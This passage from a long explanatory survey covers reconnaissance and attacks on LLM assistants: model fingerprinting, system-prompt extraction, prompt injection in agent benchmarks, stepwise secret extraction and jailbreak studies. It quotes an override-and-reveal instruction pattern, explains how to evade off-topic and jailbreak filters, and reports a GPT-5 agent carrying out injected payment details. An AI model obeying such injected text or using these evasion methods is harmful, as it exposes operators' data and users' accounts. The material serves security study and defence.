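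A dispute in June 2026 showed how strongly users can object to concealment. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on helping users develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company openly sent requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model. For requests about language model development, Fable 5 still answered, but the company reduced its effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. People far outside that share objected because nobody could be sure they were unaffected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the controversy, argues that an AI researcher would never know whether a particular answer had been affected.

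Anthropic apologised and changed the policy. In the announcement Willison quotes, the company promised that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason. OpenAI had a smaller problem of the same kind with Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company was already sending some requests to a different model while only a test version of the software displayed a notice.

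Silently weakening an answer gives an attacker very little information, since there is no clear sign that any defence acted. An honest tester doesn't see one either, and may report that the model is incompetent or, worse, rely on the result. McKenzie and colleagues recommend a much milder approach. A product can state plainly that it has declined a request, and even give the policy reason, without revealing whether a filter or the model made the decision. The policy reason helps an attacker somewhat by showing which subject to disguise, but it is also what an honest user needs most.

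### What different styles of refusal reveal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways a model can respond to a doubtful request. The model can refuse directly, without giving a reason, or explain its refusal. In redirection, it declines but offers something related. In partial compliance, it gives general information but leaves out usable details without saying so. In full compliance, it answers the question.

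The researchers asked 480 people to judge eight responses each. Participants saw a question together with an innocent or malicious purpose to imagine, then rated the response on measures such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the system again. They liked full compliance best, whatever the purpose. Among the four kinds of refusal, partial compliance did best. On every positive measure, it had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. Explained refusals rated slightly better than redirection, particularly for transparency. The nine language models the researchers tested used partial compliance less than the other kinds of refusal.

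These results concern first impressions. All the participants lived in the United States, each response was written in advance, and nobody had to use an answer for real work. The style participants liked most depends on the user not noticing that something is missing, and the anger over Claude Fable 5 suggests that people may judge that style differently once they find out.

OpenAI has moved away from flat refusals for a related reason. It says that training models either to comply fully or to refuse worked poorly for questions whose answers have both innocent and dangerous uses, such as how to ignite fireworks. For GPT-5 it introduced "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. In OpenAI's own comparison, this made the model both safer and more helpful than refusal-based training did. In the user study's terms, the GPT-5.5 reply about the software flaw is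 closer to redirection than to partial compliance, because it declines openly and then offers an alternative. The study therefore supports OpenAI's approach only indirectly.

Each style of refusal reveals different information to an attacker. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant for a refund on the fortieth day. A direct refusal reveals little more than that the request failed. An explanation that the thirty-day period has passed reveals which fact to falsify, provided the model has given the true reason. If the assistant offers an exchange instead, the attacker learns that an exchange is still available, and it may be easier to abuse.

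Partial compliance reveals the most content but is the hardest response to interpret. The attacker receives some of the information and can ask for a little more each time, but can't easily tell whether the assistant withheld a detail or never had it. This ambiguity also complicates automated attacks, which need a reliable way to recognise success. McKenzie and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers as successes because some responses merely look compliant.

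The retailer loses nothing by explaining the thirty-day rule, which is already on its returns page and which honest customers need to know. But naming the filter that blocked a message helps an attacker decide what to change, without helping a customer who has a broken kettle.

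## Identifying the model, its instructions and its tools

The wording of a refusal can also help an attacker identify the model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Google's Gemma models answered questions about their identity with a stock sentence about protecting their internal architecture, which no other model in the study produced. An attacker who recognises the model behind the retailer's assistant can practise attacks on that model elsewhere, but must still find out what the retailer has added to it, mainly the instructions and the tools.

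### How model fingerprinting works

Model fingerprinting means using a model's responses to infer which model it is. The attacker sends a set of probes, turns the replies into measurable features, such as word choice or style of refusal, and compares them with the features of known models to produce a ranked list of candidates. Pasquini and colleagues named their fingerprinting tool LLMmap after Nmap, which can identify a computer's operating system from its replies to network messages.

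Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Several of the 42 models in the study answered that they were OpenAI models, usually because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. Only one model gave its exact version. The retailer could also put a false name in the system prompt. A wrong answer is still useful if the model gives it consistently. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered "GPT-4", while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi", so their answers distinguish them.

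The amount of information an attacker needs depends on the number of candidate models. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Five such answers can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 models, so telling 40 equally likely models apart takes at least log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, or six answers. Prior knowledge reduces this amount. If the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the retailer uses one popular model, and the other 39 are equally likely, the attacker needs about 3.6 bits on average.

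Most yes-or-no probes supply far less than one bit of information about which model is the target. If one model refuses a request 90% of the time, another refuses it 70% of the time, and the two are equally likely to be the target, learning whether the target refused provides only about 0.05 bits. The full text of a reply is much more informative because models also differ in vocabulary, length and layout. Using three of its probes, LLMmap picked the right model out of 42 about 90% of the time, whereas three yes-or-no answers could distinguish at most eight models.

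A good probe for identifying a model gets different replies from different models but similar replies from the same model, whatever its system prompt. Openly harmful requests meet both conditions fairly well, because the wording of the refusal varies between models and a system prompt on an unrelated subject does little to change it. The attacker uses the refusal to identify the model, so has no reason to try to get past it.

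Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising probes, including harmful requests, questions about the model's training and messages that mixed languages, and chose eight that worked well together. To train a classifier, they simulated applications built on each of the 42 models, varying the system prompt, the randomness of the output and the use of retrieved documents. Using all eight probes, the classifier identified the correct model 95.3% of the time in applications whose system prompts and settings had not appeared in training. It most often misidentified Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with versions that other developers had trained further.

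New models appear constantly, so the researchers also built a version that stores a numerical signature for each model. Users can add a signature without retraining the classifier. This version was right 81.2% of the time on models that it hadn't been trained on but had a signature for.

### Fewer probes and a defence

*Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, to try to reduce the number of probes. A language model wrote 50 probes. The program repeatedly chose a set of them, and its reward rose with the accuracy of the resulting classifier and fell if the set was too large. It settled on three probes.

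The researchers tested those three probes on nine openly available models, with 20 attempts per model. The classifier was right in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%). Three probes chosen at random from the same pool gave 148 correct answers (82.2%), so most of the accuracy came from the pool and the classifier rather than the selection. The task was also easier than LLMmap's, because identifying one of nine equally likely models takes only 3.2 bits of information, and the researchers varied the randomness settings but not the system prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that three probes would be enough against the retailer's assistant.

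Their defence passes every answer through a second model, which rewords it before the user sees it. LLMmap's accuracy on these models fell from between 90% and 100% to between 5% and 45%. By the researchers' measure, the meaning of the answers changed little, with an average similarity of about 0.96 out of a maximum of 1 for the best rewording instructions. A high average doesn't guarantee that every detail survives, and a changed refund amount would matter a great deal to a retailer. The retailer would also pay for a second model call on every message. An attacker might recover some accuracy by training a classifier on reworded answers.

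Pasquini and colleagues tested a narrower defence that replaced any answer containing a model's name or a typical refusal phrase with a fixed sentence or another model's answer. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other kinds of probe restored most of it. They also reached about 90% accuracy with sets of 30 ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding a synonym, which a defence that looks for strange questions would not detect.

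### The effect of an unknown system prompt

LLMmap was trained with many system prompts, but most of the examples that later researchers took from it were short. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) repeated the test with 18 system prompts, including ten from public collections that resembled the long prompts of real services. It used 12 models as hidden targets and 27 as candidates. LLMmap ranked the correct model first in only 36.6% of cases when its reference answers came from a single general system prompt. It reached 57.4% when the reference answers came from many other system prompts and there were 12 candidates instead of 27.

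A long system prompt can affect an answer as much as the choice of model does. AdaptPrint, their alternative, deals with this by using the target's own answer as the starting point. An auxiliary model first writes a question on the service's subject that has a fairly stable answer without being trivial. For the retailer, it might ask which of two kettles would suit a small office. The method then makes three comparisons:

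- Each candidate answers the same question.
- Each candidate receives the first part of the target's answer and continues it, and the method compares the result with the target's real ending.
- The target and the candidates all answer a follow-up question about the first answer.

The second and third comparisons give the candidates text that the hidden system prompt has already influenced, so these comparisons partly reproduce the prompt's effect without revealing the prompt. The method scores each candidate on similarity of meaning and on shared word sequences.

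AdaptPrint ranked the correct model first in 80.6% of cases and among the top three in 90.3% when it used three starting questions, which take six messages to the target. With one starting question, accuracy was between 56% and 66%. The comparison with LLMmap comes from the developers of a competing method, so an independent test would be valuable. Still, the large gap between 95.3% and 36.6% suggests that published accuracies depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the product.

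| Test | Candidates | Messages to the target | System prompts | Correct first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, by Pasquini and colleagues | 42 | 8 | Varied, and absent from training | 95.3% |
| The same, for models left out of training | 42 | 8 | Varied, and absent from training | 81.2% |
| Three selected probes, by Kurian and colleagues | 9 | 3 | Not varied | 93.9% |
| LLMmap, by Li, Zhang and Meng | 27 | 8 | 18, many of them long | 36.6% |
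| AdaptPrint, by Li, Zhang and Meng | 27 | 6 | The same 18 | 80.6% |

LLMmap's probes also look more suspicious than AdaptPrint's. Li, Zhang and Meng ran the probes through several safety filters. A jailbreak filter flagged four of LLMmap's eight probes. A filter for off-topic messages, set up separately for each of the 18 services, rejected LLMmap's probes in 133 of 144 cases and AdaptPrint's questions in three of 54. An attacker can therefore identify the retailer's model by asking about kettles, without sending anything that resembles a jailbreak.

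Fingerprinting is less reliable when a service uses several models. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes some flagged requests to an older model, so a harmful probe might fingerprint the older model even though Fable 5 handles every normal conversation. Questions on the service's usual subject are less likely to trigger this switch, but some products also choose a model by the difficulty of the request.

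Further training also makes a model harder to recognise. Model owners face the same problem when they suspect that a competitor has built on their work without permission. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, argue that handwritten probes often fail on modified models, so they generate probes by mathematical optimisation. They tested these on about 700 modified versions of five models and report few false matches. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the true parent first for five of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 11. Customising a model therefore gives a retailer some protection, although an attacker may learn enough by identifying the model's family.

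Operators can use fingerprinting too. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up decoy services that made attacking AI agents write a short text, such as a record of a change, before they could obtain credentials. About 90% of the time, the texts and the agents' statements about themselves identified which of 15 candidate models was behind the attack.

### Why system prompts leak

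The system prompt is part of the model's input in every exchange. The abilities that let a model summarise or translate a customer's complaint also let it repeat, summarise or translate the operator's instructions. The application can't make those instructions unreadable, because the model has to read them to follow them. Unless an output filter catches the leak, confidentiality depends on the model following the instruction to keep the prompt secret rather than the user's request to reveal it.

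Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, examined the internal workings of models for a more detailed explanation of why these attacks succeed. When a model chooses the next token, it gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. In successful attacks, weight shifted away from the confidentiality instruction and towards the attacker's message during the first part of the answer, which the researchers call "attention drift". This drift is closely associated with successful leaks, and the researchers' defence, which adds trained input to strengthen the confidentiality instruction, reduced leaks in their tests.

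An attacker can also learn a model's instructions without getting the model to repeat them. If the retailer's assistant declines every refund after thirty days and recommends the shop's own brand whenever someone asks about kettles, an attacker can infer both rules. Researchers have automated this approach with programs that reconstruct a likely system prompt from a set of ordinary answers. An output filter that searches for the exact text of the prompt wouldn't detect this.

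### How often system prompts leak

Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Alibaba's and Baidu's agent-building platforms. They sent each application a collection of known extraction queries and repeated every query ten times. In total, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81.0% to 93.5%.

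An application counted as leaking in these figures if any of the queries worked reliably, so the chance that a single query succeeds may be much lower. The platforms also let almost anyone publish an assistant, and a large retailer might take more care. However, models from the main developers don't seem much more resistant. *Just Ask* (2026), which used an AI coding agent to extract the prompts of leading models, reports that 85% of the models revealed theirs on the first attempt.

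In the study by Yang and colleagues, about 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had an instruction to keep the prompt confidential. Such an instruction therefore often fails, but the study doesn't show how often it helps. The researchers never saw the prompts of the applications that didn't leak, so they couldn't tell how many of those had the same instruction.

Every leaked prompt described the application's tasks and rules. About 5.1% also revealed workflow information, such as the names of tools and the inputs they take, and 4.7% revealed material from a private document collection. Personal details of the developer, in some cases a home address, appeared in 2.9%. Access secrets appeared in 1.6%, roughly 17 applications. One popular travel planner had the key to a paid mapping service written into its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the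 developer's expense. The platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections appeared in 0.8%, and an attacker could learn from them what those defences look for.

Longer and more complicated prompts are harder to extract in full, but complexity doesn't prevent extraction. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran an existing attack on 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. Extraction got worse as the prompts grew longer and included tool descriptions, reasoning steps and defences. It also got worse when they hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed only the final answer, as the retailer's chat window does. They then designed an attack that reconstructs a prompt section by section, and it recovered more than earlier methods did.

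### Checking whether an extracted prompt is genuine

A model asked for its instructions may invent some. Its training data included many system prompts, so it can easily write a plausible one for a shop assistant, with a refund rule that the retailer has never had. An attacker who relies on the invented prompt will prepare for a system that differs from the real one.

Researchers usually check whether an extracted prompt is real by repeating the extraction in new conversations, since invented text tends to change between attempts while a real prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues asked developers for confirmation where they could. Otherwise they required at least seven of ten attempts to produce consistent content, then had two researchers review the logs separately. *Just Ask* also relied on consistency, and tested the method on prompts whose text was available elsewhere. Its extraction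 of the prompt for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the version xAI published.

Consistent answers are good evidence but not proof. A model may give the same wrong answer every time, as Phi-3-mini did about its name. An operator can also plant a decoy prompt for the model to disclose, and the decoy would pass a repetition test. An attacker can learn more by checking whether the model's behavior matches the extracted prompt. If the prompt gives a forty-five-day return window, a question about a kettle bought forty days ago should get a different answer than it would under a thirty-day rule.

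Researchers who know the real prompt still have to score how closely an imperfect copy matches it. Many studies count overlapping words, which can be badly misleading. Li, Lin and colleagues give the example of an instruction to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A false extraction that tells the agent to refuse all three steps scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap. Another version with the right meaning but different wording and layout scores 27.

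They propose three kinds of score instead. Fidelity measures how similar the two texts are, giving more weight to whole sentences and important terms than to common words. Functionality measures whether a model behaves the same way with the copied prompt as with the original. Adversarial utility measures how much the copy changes the success rate of a later attack. A copy can do well on one score and badly on another. For example, a summary of the retailer's refund rules might have low fidelity but contain everything a fraudster wants.

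### Asking assistants about themselves

Many of the same facts are available without extracting anything. Akamai, a web security company, sent simple, standalone questions to AI assistants on more than 170 websites, chosen from a list of the 500,000 most popular internet domains. It asked no follow-up questions and did not attempt injection or extraction. The assistants all came from specialist chatbot vendors.

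| Subject of the question | Prompts that succeeded | What the successful answers contained |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Tasks, products and workflows |
| Which requests it must not fulfil | 40% | Categories such as internal systems or legal advice |
| Whether it can search documents or a knowledge base | 54% | All said that it could |
| Whether it takes in material from ticketing, support or documentation systems | 56% | 37% said that it did |
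| Whether it has access to confidential data | 73% | None said that it did |
| Whether it can act through tools or connected systems | 45% | 24% said that it could |
| Which tools it has (a smaller group of assistants) | 50% | Lists or descriptions of tools |

"Succeeded" means that the assistant answered the question, whether or not the answer was sensitive. For example, an assistant might say that it can track parcels and explain the returns policy, which the retailer might publish anyway. In some rows, denials also count as successes. Of the 45% of replies that answered the question about tools, only 24% (about 11% of all replies) claimed that the assistant had any.

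The answers may also be false. Akamai counted what the assistants said, and the published results don't include a systematic check against the real systems. The answers about confidential data are the most doubtful. Akamai's staff reviewed some of the assistants by hand and concluded that a few must have had access to sensitive information to do the tasks they described. The retailer's assistant might likewise say truthfully that it can look up orders but deny having access to private data, although an order includes a name and an address. An attacker can still infer this access from the list of tasks.

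Akamai calls its results a lower bound because a patient attacker could ask follow-up questions. That is reasonable for the number of answers, but the number of correct answers could be lower than the table suggests. Akamai also sells a firewall meant to detect this kind of questioning, so it has a commercial reason to present ordinary answers as exposure. Its figures are still a useful measure of how much assistants say about themselves, and they agree with Pillar Security's experience with GPT-5 Instant.

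### What a jailbreak adds

An attacker can often learn an assistant's purpose, its document sources and some of its tools by asking politely, and can identify its model from an ordinary conversation about products such as kettles. A jailbreak is therefore useful for reconnaissance only if it reveals something these methods don't. If a security tester jailbreaks the retailer's assistant and gets a list of three tools that it would have given any customer, the tester has learned nothing new. To measure what the jailbreak contributed, the tester should ask the harmless questions first and count only the additional facts.

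For the retailer, the additional facts might include the exact wording of the instructions, a rule the assistant is instructed to keep private, or the name of an input the refund tool accepts. A jailbreak attempt also tests how firmly the model keeps to its rules. Jailbreaking contributes more when the assistant gives little information about itself. In Akamai's survey, 60% of the questions about forbidden requests got no useful answer, so an attacker who needs that information has more reason to try another method.

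A jailbreak attempt is more likely to trigger a filter or stand out in the logs than a question about parcel tracking, and a jailbroken model can invent facts just as easily as one that answers without a jailbreak. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would probably leave it until last.

### The dispute over secret system prompts

Security organisations and AI companies disagree about whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability. In a post about Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says that techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt are not cybersecurity risks and that it does not intend to prevent them. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, and xAI has released Grok's.

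MITRE takes leaks more seriously, and lists the system prompt both as an aid to further attacks and, in *Extract LLM System Prompt*, as intellectual property. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, included "System Prompt Leakage" as entry LLM07 in its 2025 top ten for language model applications. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) cites this entry.

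The six companies that received leak reports from Yang and colleagues were also divided. All of them acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu formally rated their severity, both as medium. OpenAI states in its public policy that model safety issues fit poorly into a bug bounty programme because they are not individual, directly fixable bugs. This reasoning concerns how to handle the reports and doesn't settle how much harm a leak does.

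The two sides disagree partly because they have different prompts in mind. Anthropic writes the prompts for its own products knowing that the public will read them, so it can leave out anything dangerous. The travel planner's developer assumed nobody would see the prompt and put a key in it. Anthropic's position doesn't imply that publishing the travel planner's prompt would be safe.

Credentials are the easiest thing to keep out of the prompt, because the model doesn't need them. When the model requests a route, the application's code can add the mapping service's key before sending the request. The key never enters the model's input, so extraction can't reveal it. Private documents and developers' addresses can usually be left out of the prompt too.

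Leaked access rules can show attackers where a system is weak. Yang and colleagues mention a reported vulnerability in Windsurf, an AI coding tool, in which attackers could use leaked prompt logic to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files. The leak helped attackers find the weakness, but the weakness was in the tool's protection and could have been found by other means. Likewise, the retailer loses little from a leaked refund limit once the refund code enforces it.

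Anthropic's view and MITRE's are much closer after those changes. An operator who has made them can assume the prompt will eventually become public, and a leak is then mostly a loss of privacy or business advantage. That loss matters more for some products on the GPT Store, which consist of little more than a prompt, so a competitor who copies the prompt has copied most of the product. It matters less for the retailer, whose prompt is worth very little to another shop.

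Keeping the prompt secret can also make an application less useful. In tests of seven existing defences, Yang and colleagues found that changing the prompt's wording kept applications useful but stopped few leaks, while stronger methods made the applications less useful. Their own method prevented leaks about as well as the strongest existing defences and kept applications more useful, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a retailer using a hosted model normally lacks. Accepting a less useful application to protect the prompt makes more sense for a company that sells its prompt than for a retailer.

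Some information is still useful to an attacker even when code enforces every rule. Suppose the retailer's staff review refunds above £50. Code can apply that threshold, so it doesn't need to be in the system prompt. If it is there, an attacker who reads the prompt can request £49 on the first attempt. Otherwise, they have to request refunds of different sizes and see which ones are delayed. Each request requires an order and leaves a record in the retailer's accounts.

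## From what was learned to a successful exploit

The retailer's £50 review threshold leads more directly to a successful attack than most facts an attacker can learn. Learning which model the assistant runs on helps only if the attacker changes approach, for example by switching to a technique that works on that model. Other facts can help an attacker name the right tool or disguise a request as routine business. Some of the most useful facts are not about the model, such as that strangers can post answers the assistant will later read.

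Real attacks are poor evidence of how much this knowledge matters, because attackers who prepare carefully are probably also more skilled and more patient. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving an attacker one more fact and holding everything else constant.

### Right and wrong guesses about names

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, in simulated workplaces. The agents handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team chat, and some of the text they read contains an attacker's instructions. There are 629 test cases, made by combining 97 user tasks with various attacker goals, and ordinary software checks whether the attacker's action took place.

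In one experiment, researchers planted a message written as if it came from the user, with a request that the agent do another task first. They varied the names in the message and tested each version on GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time.

| Names in the planted message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
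| Both correct | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Getting both names right raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points, about 12 successes in 629 cases, which could easily be chance. Getting one name wrong halved it. By these figures, guessing the user's name helps only if the attacker is at least about 98.7% sure of it, because a correct guess adds 0.3 points and a wrong one subtracts 22.6. Adding only the model's name doesn't help even when the attacker is certain of it. LLMmap's 95.3% accuracy at identifying models therefore wouldn't make it useful to address the model by name, though it might help in other ways.

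Correct names don't guarantee a high success rate. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of message, always with both names, to make a fictitious banking agent email out a customer's personal data. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time on most of the models tested, compared with 47.7% for both correct names in AgentDojo. The two studies used different tasks and attacker goals, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the names.

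In AgentDojo, the wording of the rest of the message made a larger difference than correct names did. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings, and the share of cases where at least one worked was about 10 points higher than the success rate of the best single wording. To get that improvement, an attacker must either plant all four messages or know in advance which one suits the task. Practising in their own account is one way to find out.

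### The task, the tools and the model family

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested a more valuable kind of knowledge on GPT-5, a leading model at the time, and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The tests used 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user task with an attacker goal.

The researchers' most successful method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, automates learning from failure. One language model writes several candidate injections, and the target agent processes them. A second model scores each one from 1 to 10 for how far the agent followed it. The program keeps the highest-scoring candidates and gives the first model the agent's replies and tool calls so it can improve them. With their settings, one search could try roughly a hundred candidates.

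In some searches the attacker knew the agent's exact task and data, while in others it had to write one message that would work across many tasks. The researchers ran both kinds with GPT-5 as the attacking model, then with the weaker GPT-5-mini.

| Target | Attacking model | Success with the exact task known | Success with a general message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
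| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Knowing the exact task made almost no difference to the stronger attacking model's success rate, but it more than tripled the weaker model's rate against Qwen3-4B and raised it sevenfold against GPT-5. Specific knowledge apparently made up for some of the weaker attacker's lack of skill. The comparison is imperfect because the search for a general message also took about four times as long.

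The low rates against GPT-5 are averages over single attempts. The researchers ran four separate searches for each condition and tested every resulting message six times. When GPT-5 was the attacker, the general messages succeeded at least once against 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the messages written for a known task. An attacker who can try repeatedly, and doesn't mind which task fails, might therefore prefer the general message.

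Knowing the type of application may still matter. The researchers developed the general messages on office, banking and team chat tasks and kept the travel tasks for a final test. Against GPT-5, the messages never succeeded on travel. Plain instructions almost never worked on travel tasks even against Qwen3-4B, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the failure. The result suggests that a skilled attacker targeting the retailer's assistant benefits from knowing that it handles returns but gains little from knowing which customer will ask next.

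All the attackers in this experiment knew the agent's tools and the inputs each tool takes, so the experiment can't show how much that knowledge helps. *TopicAttack* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model, the system prompt or the rest of the application, but even an attack designed for those conditions can still depend on a correct guess about the tools. One of the paper's examples is a planted instruction to give a stranger access to a particular brand of smart lock, which achieves nothing unless the victim has that lock and has connected it to the assistant.

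Tool knowledge also seems to matter more against stronger models, because different kinds of message work on them. Fake system alerts that claimed authority often worked on Qwen3-4B with the first or second candidate, so an attacker hardly needed to learn anything. GPT-5 mostly ignored such alerts and continued the user's task.

The messages that worked on GPT-5 resembled material the agent would normally encounter. In one test, the attacker's payment details appeared in a bill that the agent had to process. GPT-5 flagged the account number as unusual and asked for confirmation, but still included the payment details in its plan. In another, the planted text claimed that the agent had to delete a file before it could create a calendar entry. To write messages like these, an attacker needs to know what documents the agent reads and what its tools can do. GPT-5 also stopped many attacks by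 asking for more details, so an instruction is more likely to fail if it leaves out something a tool needs.

The same paper gives an indication of how useful model fingerprinting is. The researchers also used a method that improves an injection one token at a time using the target model's internal calculations, which requires a model the attacker can download. They developed injections on Qwen3-4B, kept cases where these had worked at least once, and tried them on other models. Injections written for a known task succeeded 25% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, and general ones succeeded 36% of the time. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general injections succeeded 7.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

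An attacker who discovers that the retailer uses a large Qwen model can therefore practise on a smaller Qwen model at home. If the assistant runs on GPT-5, practising on a small model is mostly wasted effort, and it is better to buy access to GPT-5 itself. In both cases the fingerprint helps the attacker choose which model to practise on, which is more useful than knowing how to address the assistant.

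### Extracting a secret in small pieces

In these experiments, knowledge was a means to some other action. When the target is confidential information, the probing can itself be the attack. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, consider an office assistant that searches a company's files and email, and an attacker who wants a document they have no right to see. They divide the attack into three phases:

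- In reconnaissance, the attacker asks harmless questions to learn how the assistant guards the secret and which documents it uses.
- In exploitation, the attacker extracts the secret, either through planted instructions or through a series of narrow questions.
- In exfiltration, the secret leaves the system. This takes no effort if the attacker is the one chatting with the assistant. If the victim is chatting, the attacker needs a channel, such as an image whose web address contains the secret and which the victim's browser loads automatically.

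Their mathematical model treats the attack as a shrinking set of possibilities. Suppose the secret is a nine-digit project code and every code is equally likely. There are 10⁹ possibilities, so the attacker's initial uncertainty, written H(S), is log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. After some answers O, the remaining uncertainty is H(S|O), and the information gained is

I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O).

At each turn, the ideal attacker asks the question with the highest expected gain. If no answer can reveal more than b bits, the attacker needs at least H(S)/b answers, which is about 30 for yes-or-no questions.

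Similar questions can yield very different amounts of information. In the paper's example dialogue, the attacker offers a nine-digit number and learns that it isn't a valid code. This rules out only one possibility in a billion, though Balashov and colleagues treat it as a clue to what the real code contains. Asking whether the first digit is five or higher would rule out half of the possibilities.

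They report that about n yes-or-no questions can extract an n-bit secret with a success rate above 99%. For all 30 answers to be right 99% of the time, each one must be right about 99.97% of the time. If the assistant answers correctly only nine times in ten, all 30 are right just 4% of the time, and the attacker has to repeat questions. The assistant may also answer confidently without having the code, which it has only if the company's search component retrieves a document that this user should not be able to read.

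The model also includes the risk of getting caught. The attacker tries to maximise the information gained minus λ times the sum of the detection probabilities at each turn, where λ is how much the attacker wants to avoid detection. Balashov and colleagues suggest that a cautious attacker will accept less information per question to lower the risk.

Slower questioning is not automatically safer, though. Suppose each blunt question yields one bit and has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. The attacker gets through 30 of them unnoticed about 21% of the time. Vaguer questions that yield a quarter of a bit each would take 120 turns. If each has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker finishes unnoticed 30% of the time, but at 2% the figure drops to 9%. The slow attack is better only if the risk per question falls by more than the information does. (These numbers are invented, and they assume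 that each question raises an alarm independently of the others.)

In one reported case, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. The attacker reportedly obtained the entire secret in most attempts against an unprotected system, but a combination of defences prevented this in more than 95% of attempts.

These figures deserve little weight. The company and its assistant were simulated, and Balashov and colleagues don't say which model they attacked. Their graph of information leaking over successive questions is illustrative and doesn't plot measured data. They announce a comparison of fast and slow attacks and a fuller evaluation, but the paper contains neither. Several of its citations lead to unrelated works. They never tested an attacker who skipped the reconnaissance phase, so the results can't show whether reconnaissance made the later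 phases more successful.

### Forbidden text and leaked data in public products

If jailbreaking gave general access to a system, a product vulnerable to jailbreaks should also leak its data. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* partly tests this. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried eight well-known jailbreak strategies on 17 popular chatbots and writing tools. Six strategies used a single message and two used a conversation. For each product and goal, the researchers wrote five prompts per strategy, sent each prompt five times, and judged the replies by hand. The results date from November 2024.

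| Goal | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, such as malware or hateful text | 20.7% to 28.3% | 39.5% to 54.6% |
| The system prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Personal data | Near 0% | 0% |

All 17 products produced forbidden content in some tests, but the same strategies rarely obtained data. Multi-turn conversations were about twice as effective as single messages at producing forbidden content. They were worse at extracting system prompts, with about two successes in 850 attempts.

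Part of the gap comes from the choice of strategies. A made-up story can give a model a reason to write something unpleasant, but not much reason to repeat its instructions. All the single-message successes with system prompts came from one strategy, which told the model to disregard its instructions and output them. It worked 9.9% of the time, and averaging it with five strategies that never worked produced the 1.6%. At least one of Yang and colleagues' extraction queries worked on 89% of their applications, so the low figures don't mean that system prompts are safe.

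The results for personal data apply even less to the retailer. A public chatbot answering a stranger usually has no customer records in its input, so a jailbreak can reveal only personal data the model memorised in training. The retailer's assistant, however, can look up names and addresses with its order tool. Whether it reveals them to the wrong person depends mostly on what that tool returns, which Unit 42's test did not measure.

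Unit 42 compared the two most effective conversational strategies it knew of with a broader mix of single messages, so the success of the conversations is weak evidence that attackers benefit from adapting to each reply. One of the two, Crescendo, does build on the model's previous answers. But the best single-message strategy, storytelling, succeeded between 52.1% and 73.9% of the time on forbidden content, more than either conversational strategy. An attacker who already knew that storytelling worked would not have needed to learn from the replies.

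### ForcedLeak

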